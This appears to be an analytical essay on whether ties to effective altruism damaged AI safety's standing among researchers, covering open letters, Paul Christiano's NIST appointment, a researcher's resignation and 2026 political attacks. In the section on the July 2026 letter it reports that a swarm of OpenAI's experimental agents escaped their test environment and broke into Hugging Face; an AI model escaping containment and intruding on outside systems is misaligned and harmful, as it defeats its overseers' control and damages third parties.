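On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 people who had signed it at launch included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, many lesser-known professors, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

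FTX had filed for bankruptcy six and a half months earlier, and the centre had received at least $6.5 million from it. Famous scientists still signed when the centre asked them to, which is good evidence that the scandal had not made AI risk a disreputable subject among leading researchers.

The signatures are weaker evidence that the signatories trusted the centre. The statement was one sentence long and did not commit anyone to a policy, so a researcher could sign it without caring who was behind it. Many signatories may not have known about the FTX money, since the estate did not go to court over it until October.

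The list also can't show who stayed away. If FTX had put off a third of the people who would otherwise have signed, the statement would have had about 350 signatories at launch instead of 525. Nobody would have noticed, because the statement would still have received wide newspaper coverage with the remaining names.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 28 July, employees of all the leading American AI companies published a much more demanding open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the government to slow down the "frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch, and The Stanford Review reports 1,300 signatures.

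In November 2023, OpenAI's staff demanded the removal of a supposedly over-cautious board. Less than three years later, people at the same company and its rivals were asking the government to restrain their employers. Signing was also riskier this time, because it meant publicly criticising the industry that paid them, and a real slowdown could reduce the value of their shares.

The signatories are technical staff and other employees with close knowledge of AI, so the letter is probably the best evidence that AI safety's cause kept or gained standing inside the companies. But most of the companies' many thousands of employees did not sign. The attack on Hugging Face had also just given everyone a concrete reason to worry, so a researcher who despised effective altruists could have signed because of that incident alone.

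Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Neither has EA in its name, and most signatories probably didn't know who the groups' donors and staff were. People who avoid the EA label hope to win support for the cause in this way without the question of EA coming up, but it came up six weeks later.

An earlier letter from 2026 also suggests that ties to EA put few people off. During a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, more than 60 OpenAI employees and 300 Google employees asked their companies to support Anthropic's position, according to a news report quoted in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*. They sided with the company with the closest ties to EA, against their employers' commercial interest. However, the dispute was about weapons, and many people who think extinction is far-fetched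 have strong opinions about weapons.

### Paul Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

A 2024 case is more worrying for AI safety because scientists reportedly objected to a colleague's EA ties. They worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In November 2023, following an executive order by President Biden, NIST became home to a new US AI Safety Institute.

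In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign because the institute was expected to appoint Paul Christiano. Employees reportedly feared that his association with EA and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Christiano had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which had taken FTX money.

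The story relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". One said the agency had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The decision reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

Readers in EA doubted the sourcing of VentureBeat's story. It did not say how many people had threatened to leave, so there could have been as few as two. One reader suspected that the sources didn't work at NIST, since the reporter would surely have said so if they did. Another replied that a source afraid of exposure might not want even that much in print. A third thought the story was more likely than not to be broadly right.

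Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the named source in the article, was more balanced. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is surprising praise for a machine learning specialist, and at least one reader questioned it. Kaushik also said he understood the scientists' apprehension. NIST was known for careful measurement, and it now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

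Staff could therefore have objected to the secrecy of the hiring, to the subject of the new institute, or to EA. In December 2023, members of Congress from both parties had already criticised NIST for a lack of transparency about research grants connected with the institute, including a possible one to RAND, a think tank with EA ties. The reporter mentioned Bankman-Fried only to explain what EA was, and did not mention OpenAI's board. But the timing may have mattered, since the board had dismissed Altman less than four months earlier, and a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried that same month.

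In April Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety, in charge of designing and running tests of the most advanced models. She announced four other members of the leadership team at the same time. VentureBeat had reported threats to resign but no actual resignations. The appointment went ahead despite the reported threats, but that mostly reflects Raimondo's opinion of Christiano, not that of NIST's scientists.

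If the report was accurate, this is the clearest known example of scientists holding EA ties against a safety researcher with an excellent technical record. Avoiding the label would not have helped Christiano, because his connections were well known. But most of NIST's scientists are not ML researchers, and the reported objection was about neutrality, which matters more at a standards agency than in a university department.

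Christiano's EA ties did not hold him back for long. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) introduced him as that year's Hinton lecturer and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent. Two directors with EA ties had lost their seats at OpenAI three years earlier, and Christiano's ties to the movement went back further than theirs.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long post on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he also complained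 that the companies were not acting responsibly.

Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. That answers the common objection that warnings from AI companies advertise how powerful their products are. Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him, according to *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* on the marketing trade site ContentGrip.

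Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped establish AGI as a research field in the 2000s, cited ties to effective altruism as a reason to discount the resignation in his essay "Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook". Researchers rarely discount a colleague's views publicly on those grounds.

Goertzel's distrust, however, predates the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis. His 2010 essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", linked in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, attacked the organisation that is now Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had disagreed with the same people for sixteen years, and now used the label "EA" for them. He also runs projects that aim to build AGI quickly and in a decentralised way, so a slowdown would hurt his own work.

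The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, went further and claimed that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face attack, *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated campaign for a government slowdown. Its evidence about Coxon is mostly timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post appeared, his account was less than a week old, and a lawyer from Encode AI was one of three people who shared the post within 15 minutes.

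This suggests that Coxon planned his publicity and that some safety advocates knew about it beforehand. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first because they want to be heard. The newspaper identified no tie between Coxon himself and EA, and good publicity has no bearing on whether his warning is true.

The links to FTX are even more indirect. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund, but he worked there in 2024 and 2025, long after FTX collapsed. The Future Fund was among the largest donors to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and published its findings a month after the letter. The Stanford Review treats old accounts on EA's forum, former jobs and even past romances as further evidence of coordination.

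Most of these connections are probably real, since AI safety is a small field that EA donors paid for. A newspaper looking for EA ties among the organisers of almost any AI safety project would find some. The connections are a good reason to ask who organised the letter, but they don't explain why more than a thousand employees, many of whom presumably had no such ties, signed it.

### The Trump administration's attacks

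A week after Coxon's post, the US government began attacking effective altruism. By then Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed with him. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Conservative newspapers also criticised the movement, and AFP quotes the New York Post calling it a "wacky cult".

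These officials wanted to prevent AI regulation, which they thought would help China, and some were angry about Anthropic's limits on military use. In early 2026, Trump had already called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Forlini argues that attacking EA was a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety could lead to laws. Cryptocurrency was not among the officials' complaints, and FTX appears only as background in Scribner's account. The conflict would very probably have happened even if Bankman-Fried had stolen nothing.

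DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* gives a sympathetic account of how right-wing users of X reacted to Coxon. They first suspected a campaign, then looked up who funded the organisations involved and found effective altruism (EA). They already opposed the slowdown by then, so the EA name gave them another argument against it but did not change their minds.

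FTX did make the name "effective altruism" more useful as an insult. Critics on the left still use FTX as their main example. A New Republic article on the feud with the White House presents Bankman-Fried as EA's most notorious follower and uses him to show how its reasoning can go wrong. Without him, a Pentagon press officer might have thought the name sounded too pleasant to use as criticism.

The OpenAI board crisis may have had a more specific effect. The Stanford Review's allegations about 2026 closely resemble the coup story of November 2023, with a letter and a resignation in place of a boardroom vote. The resemblance doesn't prove that the earlier story influenced the later one, since people have told such stories about unpopular minorities for centuries. But anyone in the technology industry who remembered the board crisis would have found this version easy to believe.

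Newer politics therefore seems to explain most of the hostility of autumn 2026, with critics using FTX as an example and perhaps the board crisis as evidence of a plot. The practical effect on ML researchers is hard to predict. An American professor who depends on federal grants now has a reason to avoid EA that did not exist in 2023. Others may think better of EA because this administration dislikes it. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people were "curious to learn about us now", though someone in his position would be expected to say so.

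Dropping the EA label would not protect researchers from this kind of political attack. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* links to a May 2026 essay about lobbyists who smeared two academics worried about AI, the physicist Max Tegmark and the ML professor David Krueger, as stooges of China, an insult that did not depend on any connection to effective altruism.
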